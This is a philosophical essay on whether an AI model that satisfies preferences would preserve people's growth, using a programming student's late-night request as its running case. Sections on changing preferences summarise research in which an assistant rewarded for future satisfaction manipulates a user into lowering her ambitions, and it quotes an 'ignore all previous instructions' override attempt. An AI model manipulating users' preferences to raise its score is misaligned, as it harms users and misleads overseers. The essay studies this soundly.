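The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a standard in *Nudge* (2008) that seems to avoid both problems. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. For example, a cafeteria might put the fruit in front of the cake. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They think people often choose badly by their own standards, so they use as their standard the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

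Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this method preference purification. An observer starts from a person's choices, removes the effects of whatever distorted her reasoning, and treats the result as her real preferences. The method would suit the defence because an assistant could refuse the student's request and say that it followed her own ranking.

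The objection is that there may be no such ranking. Thaler and Sunstein observe that people's choices vary with irrelevant details, like the position of the cake. To correct these choices, they need underlying preferences that do not vary. Infante and colleagues think this assumes that every person contains a perfectly rational agent, and that ordinary psychology is a shell that stops this agent from getting what it wants. Economists who use the method do not explain how the inner agent would reason its way to consistent preferences.

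Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. They ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would also depend on where the cake is. He would know exactly what the cake contains and what it would do to his health, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much he should care about either compared with the taste.

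They also describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a chocolate bar in a week, but this doesn't show whether the chocolate bar or the apple is the rational choice. The student's preference also changes during the day, from practice at breakfast to code at eleven at night. Tiredness may distort her choice at night, but at breakfast she may fail to imagine how tired she will be.

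Thaler and Sunstein's condition of complete self-control seems to favour the choice she makes at breakfast. But to apply it, the assistant must already have decided that her plan expresses what she really wants and her urge to stop does not, which is the point in dispute.

A more cautious method, which Infante and colleagues attribute to the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, discards the choices a person made while her judgement was impaired. It then ranks two options only if the remaining choices agree. Suppose the assistant ignores the student's choices after ten at night, and finds that she took the hint seven times and the code three times on Saturday afternoons. The method gives no ranking, so the assistant has no purified preference to follow.

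Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has presumably misread the prices. An assistant could safely correct a student who believed that copying code would prepare her for the exam. But if she already knew that it wouldn't and still wanted the code, the assistant would have no false belief to correct.

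### Replies to the objection

One of the defences of purification that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised was by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. After he replied, they acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he did not fully endorse the approach they had criticised. Hausman favours purified preferences as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudging people towards them. An assistant could follow him by using its best estimate of her purified preferences to review how the term had gone, but not to turn down a request.

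*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later paper, defends purification without relying on the inner agent. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, we can ask which preferences would make her attitudes coherent without supposing that a perfect reasoner inside her already holds them. This makes purification more plausible as psychology, but it may not settle what the assistant should do, because the student could become coherent by giving up either the code or the ambition to program.

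In a 2017 article, Sugden also questioned whether people really want anyone to nudge them towards healthy lifestyles. Someone can wish he ate less cake and still not want the cafeteria manager to do anything about it. Sunstein replied in 2018 that many nudges help people get what they already want, and that many people admit to self-control problems and so can welcome help with them. He conceded that the standard gives no single answer when a person would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge shapes what she comes to prefer. Sugden published a response the same year.

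The student fits Sunstein's account of self-control if she admits that she is tempted and wants help. If she would be equally happy as a programmer or a historian, his concession applies to her. Even her admission would not show how much help she wants. Most of the bank customers who were offered a locked account in the Philippines turned it down, though it might have helped them save.

Collins writes in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden went on to propose basing economics on contractarianism instead of utilitarianism. Contractarians judge an arrangement by whether each person it affects could agree to it, so an outside planner need not work out what is best for them. An assistant designed on this principle would offer the student terms, such as hints on weeknights with a stated way to opt out, and let her accept or decline. If she accepted, any later refusal would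 rest on her consent.

### Parents and personal trainers

Russell's comparison with parents seems to offer a simpler defence of refusing requests. A parent who makes a child tie his own shoelaces does not first establish that the child wants to. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child has made no mistake, since chocolate really is pleasant and he is too young to understand the reasons against it. The parent overrides his wish for the sake of his welfare, and is entitled to because she is responsible for him.

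This authority does not come from the child's preferences, so it cannot help a defence that relies on preferences alone. Nobody has placed an adult user in an AI system's care, either. Developers also distinguish adults from minors. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's assistant Claude should treat users as adult members of the public unless there are signs to the contrary, and as people who can determine what is good for them. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 because teenagers "have different developmental needs than adults". Parental reasoning might justify some firmness with a fifteen-year-old, but it does not apply to the student, who is at university.

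A personal trainer is a better model. He can tell a client to keep going after she has asked to stop, because she hired him to do that and can dismiss him. He can also turn down requests for his own reasons, such as his professional standards or his dislike of her music. A friend could likewise decline to write the student's code because he would rather go to bed. A preference-satisfying AI has no such reasons, so only the student's preferences or other people's can justify a refusal.

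### Five answers at eleven at night

The assistant has more options than giving her the code or refusing. It could:

- **Comply**, and hand over the code, perhaps with an explanation.
- **Ask** whether she wants the code or a hint, and follow her answer.
- **Remind** her that in September she said she wanted to be able to program, offer a hint, and give her the code if she asks again.
- **Delay**, by offering hints now and the code in an hour.
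- **Refuse** to supply code for this assignment at all.

These are in rising order of interference, although the details can change the order. A delay that runs past the deadline amounts to a refusal, and repeating a reminder six times is a form of pressure.

Suppose that the assistant judges a response by whether she would endorse it on reflection, and let p be the probability that she would. If a response brings a benefit b when she would endorse it and a cost c when she would not, its expected value compared with complying is

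pb − (1 − p)c

The table uses invented figures in which the cost of being wrong rises faster than the benefit of being right.

| Response | Benefit if she would endorse it | Cost if she would not | Better than complying if p is above | Best of the five if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | – | below 17% |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% | 17–29% |
| Remind | 1 | 0.3 | 23% | 29–63% |
| Delay | 2 | 2 | 50% | 63–88% |
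| Refuse | 3 | 9 | 75% | above 88% |

Refusing is better than complying once p passes 75%, but delaying is better than refusing until p reaches about 88%. In the earlier example, a student who agreed to take a hint at the risk of losing marks had an 86% chance of wanting to learn. Even if everyone who wanted to learn would endorse the assistant's interference, that would support a delay rather than a refusal. A student who merely said yes when asked whether she wanted to learn had a 54% chance, which would support a reminder. In reality, p would differ between responses, because many people who would welcome a reminder would resent a refusal.

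This calculation gives her right to decide no weight of its own. A patient may refuse surgery even if her doctor is 95% sure that she will regret it, so it also matters what entitles the assistant to interfere. The next table gives the strongest response that each ground for interfering would support in three situations. In the last, she tells the assistant at eleven o'clock that she no longer cares about programming.

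| Ground | She declared the aim last week | The assistant only infers the aim | She withdraws the aim tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier consent | Remind, or delay or refuse if she asked for that | Ask | Comply, or delay if she had agreed that changes would wait until morning |
| Later approval | Delay, if she was glad of earlier delays | Remind | Remind |
| "As judged by themselves" | Delay until she is rested | Ask | Delay once |

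An assistant is justified in refusing a user's request only if she earlier asked it to refuse such requests. If it has only inferred that she wants to learn, she hasn't agreed to be refused, and she may be a professional rather than a learner. The assistant could still mention that many students in her position are glad to have tried a hint first, since she would lose only a few seconds if it had guessed wrong.

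Withdrawal is the hardest case because tired people say things they don't mean, but people also sincerely change their minds. Under Thaler and Sunstein's standard, the assistant could wait until she had slept before acting on her announcement, since her attention and self-control are at their worst at that hour. If she repeated it the next day and the assistant delayed again, nothing she said could count against the aim it had assigned to her. A prediction that she will regret giving up is an even weaker reason to delay, because her regret depends partly on what the assistant does now.

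### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

Askell and colleagues discuss almost exactly the student's request. They want Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but they accept reliance if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said they want to build their own skills, or if Claude has good reason to think dependence would be bad for them. Claude should therefore give the working programmer his code without a lesson, but it has a reason to treat the student's request differently because of what she declared in September.

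It is less clear how differently Claude would respond. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix the bug as asked. They also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. On the most natural reading, Claude could ask the student about her goal or remind her of it, offer a hint, and then write the code if she insisted.

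Infante and colleagues' objection applies to reflective endorsement too, since there may be no settled fact about what the student would endorse. But Anthropic doesn't rely on endorsement alone. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see support for a person's growth as a sign of care, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. A system that follows this guidance has standards besides its user's preferences, so it isn't purely a preference-satisfying AI.

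OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own firm rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then users' instructions. A later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level, so if the student told ChatGPT last week to withhold finished code and asks for it tonight, ChatGPT should follow tonight's request. The model may politely push back if a request seems to go against her interests, but it should respect her final decision. It should refuse a request only if these rules and instructions require it to.

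OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a "weak preference towards self-actualization". This is a mild version of the defence's claim that people want to grow. But the models should use the assumption only to interpret ambiguous requests, not to override what someone with authority has asked for. It might lead a model to explain the code it gives a user, but not to withhold code the user has clearly requested.

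A developer can set a firmer limit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give a ninth-grade student hints, not solutions. When the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the correct response is to keep guiding him. OpenAI says that people who make customised versions of ChatGPT can also act as developers. The programming student could therefore build a tutor on Sunday and tell it not to give her code. On Tuesday, as its user, she should be unable to persuade it to give her code, although she could still edit the tutor or open an ordinary chat.

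OpenAI revised these rules in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises. Both companies also say their models do not always behave as intended.

### A good assistant in place of satisfied preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating a person's preferences as the target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and between contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to match them, as the student's case illustrates. The paper proposes that AI systems instead meet standards suited to their social role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in those standards would negotiate and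 agree on them.

This would remove the need to prove that a refusal matches what the student really wants. A human tutor who declines to do a pupil's homework needs no theory of the pupil's inner rational agent, because declining is part of a tutor's job. A general-purpose assistant's role is less clear, since the same system is a tutor to the student and something like a typist to the professional. It would still have to find out which role the student wanted it to play tonight, or follow an agreed rule about who decides.

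Universities, employers and students might agree that assistants should first give hints to people who say they want to learn. Or they might agree that assistants should do as adults ask, in which case the student's growth would have no special protection. Under the first rule, growth would depend on the agreement rather than on satisfying each person's preferences. A defender could answer that people prefer to live under such a rule. That may be true, and they could at least vote on it when they were not working late at night. But the rule would also bind people who had voted against it, and refusing their requests would have to be justified by what other people wanted.

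Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects to Russell's model for a different reason. She argues that an AI system should model people as autonomous in Immanuel Kant's sense, able to choose their ends for reasons, including moral ones, and therefore as more than bundles of preferences. In her example, a patient fears the pain of a treatment she knows she needs, so she refuses it. Wright worries that a preference-satisfying AI would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. If the patient strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the AI would at best treat her like a child who refuses her medicine. A Kantian AI would accept that she had willed her own happiness but not the treatment. It would respect her decision first, and then help her with her fear.

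Russell's defenders can reply that people may value making their own choices for its own sake, as in Ji's model, where part of the value lies in the act of choosing. A machine that served all of someone's preferences would then have a reason to treat her choice as more than a step towards her overall good. Wright would presumably reply that this makes respect for a person's will depend on how strongly she happens to want it respected.

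The medical case also differs from the student's because the patient wants to be left alone, so respecting her will means doing nothing. The student is asking for help, and a person can respect her freedom without writing her code. A Kantian assistant could therefore decline without coercing her, but it would need a reason, and Wright rules out "you don't really want this." It would more likely offer to help with whatever made the bug feel hopeless, and give her the code if she still wanted it.

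Wright fears that powerful AI systems that treat people as creatures with preferences to satisfy might eventually make them "happy animals", and she thinks people should strive for something better. This is close to the worry about stagnation. But her proposal would not force anyone to strive. If the student calmly decided at breakfast to let a machine write all her code from then on, a Kantian assistant would have to respect that decision too.

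## Whether the desire to improve would last, and how far it reaches

A preference-satisfying AI protects people's growth only as long as they want to grow. The self-improvement defence therefore works only if the desire to improve survives years of living with machines that can do the work. It also depends on what people desire. Someone who only wants to have a skill might let an AI give it to her without practice, and nobody can ask for a kind of growth they have never thought of.

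### Russell's doubt about curiosity

The main reason to doubt that the desire would last comes from the interview in which Russell made his remark about shoelaces. He does not think scientific curiosity comes naturally. Children who survive alone in the wild learn to stay alive, he said, but they do not write poetry or try to learn physics. In his view, such curiosity grew out of thousands of years of culture, which sustains it by rewarding learning with grades, praise and Nobel prizes.

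Russell thinks societies reward learning mostly because they have needed competent people. Once machines do the work, that need disappears, and he fears the rewards could decay very quickly unless people take steps to keep them. An optimist might reply that the rewards express ideals, perhaps those of the Enlightenment, and would survive a change in the economy.

The example of the wild children supports only part of this argument. They grew up without language or company, so their case shows that people need a culture to become curious, but not what sustains a culture of learning. Some practices outlast their usefulness. Parents still pay for piano lessons, although recordings long ago made it unnecessary to have a pianist in the house. Other practices fade quickly. Few people now memorise telephone numbers, for example.

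It may take decades to find out whether Russell is right. The programming student learned to admire knowledge from parents and teachers who grew up when people needed it, so we can't infer much from her curiosity about how curious her grandchildren will be.

Russell's suggested remedy is a culture and an education that produce curious adults. A defender can say that people who want such a culture could have an AI system help them maintain it. But these people would have to act while they still cared about curiosity.

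### Chess after the machines won

Chess suggests that people may keep learning something long after machines surpass them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, and today a free program on a phone can beat any human player. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, opened in 2007 and announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. The next month, it counted more than 10 million active members in a single day for the first time.

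Pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* (2020) probably explain much of this growth. Still, people clearly kept playing chess even though computers had become better at it.

The figures also represent a small share of the world's people. A hundred million members would be about one in 80, even if nobody had two accounts and nobody had stopped playing, and ten million is about one in 800. Many people also play for years without improving. Even the club members with the help button, who had joined to improve, asked for more and more moves.

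Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Very few people ever played it for a living, so the machines took away little practical reward. Most players can still enjoy beating a friend or finding a clever move. Players who wanted to be the best there was had the most to lose. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, lost a match to the AI system AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired in 2019, he explained that even the top human player could no longer be the best.

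Unlike chess, programming is something many people learn to get a job, so horse riding may be a closer comparison. Many people once needed to ride, but engines took over the work, and riding is now a minority hobby. If every useful skill went the same way, each would keep some enthusiasts. A defender could accept this, since nobody needs every skill, and one person might ride while another learned Greek. Stagnation would then threaten the people who had no such pursuit, and the popularity of chess does not show how many there would be.

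### Wanting less of what one no longer pursues

A desire can also fade within one person's lifetime. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster analysed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person unintentionally comes to hold it because other options are out of reach. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning through experience that one prefers something else.

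One way to tell adaptation from learning is to restore the lost option and see whether the preference changes. Suppose the student says programming bores her after a year in which the assistant gave her finished code. If her interest returns during a month without the assistant, she had probably adapted to having the work done for her. If she has tried both programming and history and still prefers history, she has learned something about herself.

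Unlike the fox, who couldn't reach the grapes, the student can learn to program whenever she likes. She only has to turn down an easier option. But choosing can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain. If the finding carries over to learning, each evening on which the student takes the code would make practice a little less attractive to her, especially if she was unsure how much she wanted to learn.

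The same review gives some reason for hope. People tend to persist with things they have already invested in, even when they would do better to stop. A student who has spent 30 evenings hunting for bugs may keep programming partly for that reason, so what she does in the first weeks of term could matter more than what she does later.

Elster used adaptive preferences to question whether societies should aim to satisfy people's wants, since circumstances may already have shaped those wants. The same objection applies to a preference-satisfying AI.

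### When an assistant gains from lower ambitions

An assistant might also change what a person wants because it scores better when she wants less. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat healthily, so it helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

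The paper extends the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker that collects rewards over time. In that model, the rewards for each action stay the same. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how she judges an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ, so designers must decide whether to evaluate each moment by the θ she has at that moment, the one she started with, or some other.

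Suppose the student's assistant helps her through a 12-week term, and she rates her satisfaction each week out of 10. While she wants to program, she gives a week of hints 4 and a week of finished code 1. If she stopped caring whether she could program, she would give hints 3 and code 9. The assistant could offer hints all term, or it could supply code from the start while remarking that hardly anyone needs to program any more, in which case she would stop caring after two weeks. With these invented ratings, which approach satisfies her preferences better depends on the scoring rule.

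| Whose judgement counts | Hints all term | Code, with her ambition talked down |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in each week, as it then is | 12 × 4 = 48 | 2 × 1 + 10 × 9 = 92 |
| Hers at the end of term, applied to every week | 12 × 4 = 48 | 12 × 9 = 108 |
| Hers at the start of term, applied to every week | 12 × 4 = 48 | 12 × 1 = 12 |

Under the first rule, an assistant that talks down her ambition scores slightly worse for two weeks and better from the fourth week onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases. If a person would be more satisfied on average after a permanent change than she could ever be without it, a system that adds up her satisfaction over a long enough period will always do best by changing her.

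Making the assistant look less far ahead only partly solves the problem. If it looked three weeks ahead, hints would score higher, by 12 points to 11. But if it looked only as far as her reaction to the next reply, it would give her the code at eleven at night, because that is what pleases her then. A system trained on single replies cannot learn to wear down her ambition through a campaign lasting weeks, but it may still wear it down without one.

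The rule that counts only her original wishes can trap people, although it looks safer. If the assistant first met her after she had stopped caring, then under this rule it would supply code for ever and, if her interest revived, talk her out of it again. An original ambition can also be a mistake. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI system encourages him until he becomes one. He hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

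Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find fault with all of them. The most cautious, which they propose themselves, allows the assistant to act only in ways that every self the person might become would consider at least as good as having no assistant. Suppose that without an assistant the student would rate her weeks 3 while she was ambitious and 2 if she stopped minding. Hints would pass, since both selves prefer them to no assistant, and code would fail. But if her contented self found hints so annoying that she preferred having no assistant, hints would fail too. In some of the paper's examples, the rule doesn't allow the AI system to do anything.

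They also point out that the scores could be the same if the student were a perfectionist who had been making herself ill over a course she did not need. In that case, an assistant that talked down her ambition might be doing what a good friend would do. So the scores alone don't show whether a change in someone's desires is a loss or a relief.

These arguments are theoretical and do not show that any assistant has lowered its users' ambitions. An AI system could also cause such a change without intending to. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes a film service that keeps recommending a type of film its customer only moderately enjoys. People tend to like things more as they become familiar, so she may grow to enjoy these films, and the service's predictions then look more accurate. Similarly, if an assistant always offered the student code because it expected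 the student to want it, the student could come to want it.

### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and they propose rules for how the systems may do so. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. In their sketch, the AI system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five limits on how it may affect her preferences and beliefs. The last column of the table shows how each limit applies to the student.

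| Limit | What it asks of the assistant | How the student could still lose her ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers low | Giving up programming would end the conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her with few regrets at the end | Her contented later self would have none |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to a baseline | The baseline might fall too |
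| Epistemic integrity | Avoid worsening factual errors that shape her preferences | She could lose interest without being misinformed |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants | It might be sure that she no longer cares |

Bounded influence does most to stop an assistant from talking her out of programming. It compares her expected preferences at each time t with those she would have had under a baseline, such as having no assistant:

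gap(t) = distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline

Designers set one limit on the gap at any time and another on the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Suppose her wish to program has a strength of 10 at the start of term and would fall to 7 by the end without the assistant. If the assistant brings it down to 4, the gap is 3, which a limit of 2 would rule out.

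But if Russell is right about culture, her wish might fall to 4 even without an assistant. An assistant that left it at 4 would then be within the limit, while one that revived her interest and brought it back to 10 would break the limit. Kanwal and Tran partly anticipate this difficulty. They suggest that the baseline in education might be a human tutor, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly where people's preferences are already leading them into harm. A designer who chose the tutor as the baseline would be deciding that the student ought to stay interested, and would need some reason besides the student's preferences.

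Empowerment is the limit that most favours growth, because someone who can program has more choices later than someone who cannot. It applies mainly when the assistant is uncertain about the student's aims, and with a first-year student it should be uncertain most of the time.

Kanwal and Tran do not say how to measure preferences, where to set the limits or which baseline to use, and they describe their five limits as one possible set. Their measure of well-being includes objective aspects of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. If people kept improving themselves under such a system, it would be partly because of standards its designers had added.

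### A skill as a gift

Even a desire that lasts may not lead to learning. Suppose a far more capable AI system could make the student a good programmer overnight by altering her brain. Like the pill that gave people fluent Spanish, this would count as growth under the definition of stagnation used so far, and it would satisfy her if she wanted only the skill. But if she wanted to become a programmer through her own effort, it would defeat her purpose.

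Most people probably want to earn some abilities themselves and would be happy to be given others. A surgeon's patients care whether she can operate, not how she learned, and she may feel the same about most of her skills but be proud of having taught herself the cello. She might accept knowledge of anatomy as a gift but refuse the ability to play the cello, so a preference-satisfying AI would have to ask her about each skill.

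The machine could also alter her desires. Taking away her wish to program would end her frustration but would not satisfy the wish, just as a lender who forgets a debt has not been repaid. Giving her a new desire, however, can satisfy one she already has. If she has long wished she were keen on practising, a machine that made her keen would satisfy that second-order desire, and she would then do the practice herself. Being given the keenness might do more for her growth than being given the skill.

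Robert Nozick considered machines like these in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine would give people any experiences they chose while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they had. The student who enjoys her hints every night but still cannot write a loop is in a mild version of the same situation. Some later experiments suggest that people refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have, so their refusal is imperfect evidence of what they value.

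Nozick imagined a transformation machine that would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be. He noted that some people would consider using it cheating, but that someone who had used it would still face obstacles and could strive for something higher. He also asked whether she had earned her new starting point any less than people earn their genes and upbringing.

That reply is weaker if she can use the machine again whenever she meets an obstacle, because effort would then always be optional. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and he thought that people whose every need was met would have only games left. Learning to program would become like chess, something people do the hard way because they like it that way. The chess figures leave it uncertain whether most people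 would do this, and for many people, part of the satisfaction of learning something difficult is that they couldn't have got it any other way.

### Seeking a value one does not yet grasp

So far, the student has known roughly what she wanted, but Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who do not. One of her examples is a student in a music class who does not yet enjoy classical music much but wants to learn to appreciate it for its own sake. He cannot say what is good about it because he is still hoping to find out.

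Rosen (2019), in *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens*, explains that Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition and self-cultivation. Someone who takes up programming for a salary she already values has an ambition, whereas an aspirant is learning to value something new. Rosen's example of an aspirant is a person who does not yet value writing a novel enough to begin one, but can see the value of being someone who would.

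Callard calls an aspirant's reasons proleptic, meaning they anticipate reasons she does not yet have. The summary on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Aspiration* calls them "acknowledged defective versions" of the reasons she expects to grasp eventually. The music student might promise himself chocolate for sitting through a symphony. He knows chocolate is a poor reason to listen to music, and he hopes to need it less each time.

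Many philosophers think that a person has reason to do only what she could arrive at by reasoning well from her current desires. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that an aspirant's reasons do not fit this view, because learning to value something new cannot be a way of satisfying the values one already has. This matters for the defence because a machine that worked out what to do from the music student's present values would miss the point of what he was doing.

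An AI system could not easily fill the gap by predicting what a person will value. Villiger considers choices whose outcomes a person can evaluate only by living through them, such as becoming a parent. The system could find out how much similar people valued the outcome, but he might value it differently. It could also study what he has written and chosen, but none of that would concern an experience he has never had. Even a perfect prediction would leave open how much weight his future values should have against his present ones.

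Gradual change makes the problem easier. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason reports that Callard thinks people become parents gradually. They imagine parenthood, spend time with children and learn a little of what being a parent would mean, both before and after any moment of decision. An assistant could help with steps like these without knowing where they led. It could suggest a shorter symphony this week, ask the music student what he noticed, and use his answer to choose the next one.

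*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants seem to feel no desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. If real music students usually enjoy some of the music from the start, that helps the defence, because they already have a desire that a preference-satisfying AI can work with. Even on Callard's account, the music student wants to come to love music. The AI can serve that wish, although neither it nor the student can yet judge his progress very well.

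### Growth that nobody has asked for

Some people have no wish to develop new interests. Many adults love something that a teacher or friend once pushed on them, and few children ask for their first reading lesson. An AI system that served only present desires, including desires about desires, would have no reason to introduce music to a man who had never felt that anything was missing. He might be willing to learn the things he already cares about and still never come to care about anything new.

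The best reply is that many people have an open-ended desire to learn. A reader can ask a librarian for a good book unlike any she has read, and the librarian satisfies that request by choosing one she could not have named. Similarly, a person who wants to keep discovering things worth caring about already wants, in a general way, the particular pursuits she will discover. A preference-satisfying AI would therefore have a reason to take her to the concert.

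An open-ended desire covers many kinds of improvement for the people who have it, but the personality surveys found that incurious people were no more likely than others to want to be more open to experience. Such a desire is also easy to satisfy with very little. A surprising fact each morning counts as something new, and the assistant could not infer from the desire alone that a year of Greek would be better. The vaguer the desire, the more the assistant's designers have to decide what would count as fulfilling it.

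The librarian's kind of help also resembles the manipulation that Carroll and colleagues fear. A man may find his first symphony boring but, a year later, be grateful to whoever made him listen. His ratings would start low and then rise, as the student's did when the assistant talked down her ambition. An assistant rewarded for producing that pattern could lead people towards music or away from programming, whichever was easier.

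The two cases differ mostly in what the person agreed to and how much of the change was her own work. The reader asked for something unfamiliar and can put the book down. Callard's music student knows that he is trying to change, and he does the listening himself. The student whose ambition fades had asked to be able to program, but her assistant changed what she wanted. An assistant could therefore offer unfamiliar things to people who had said they would welcome them, and tell them it was doing so. It would still have nothing to offer the contented man, who wants no surprises, though it could perhaps ask him again from time to time.
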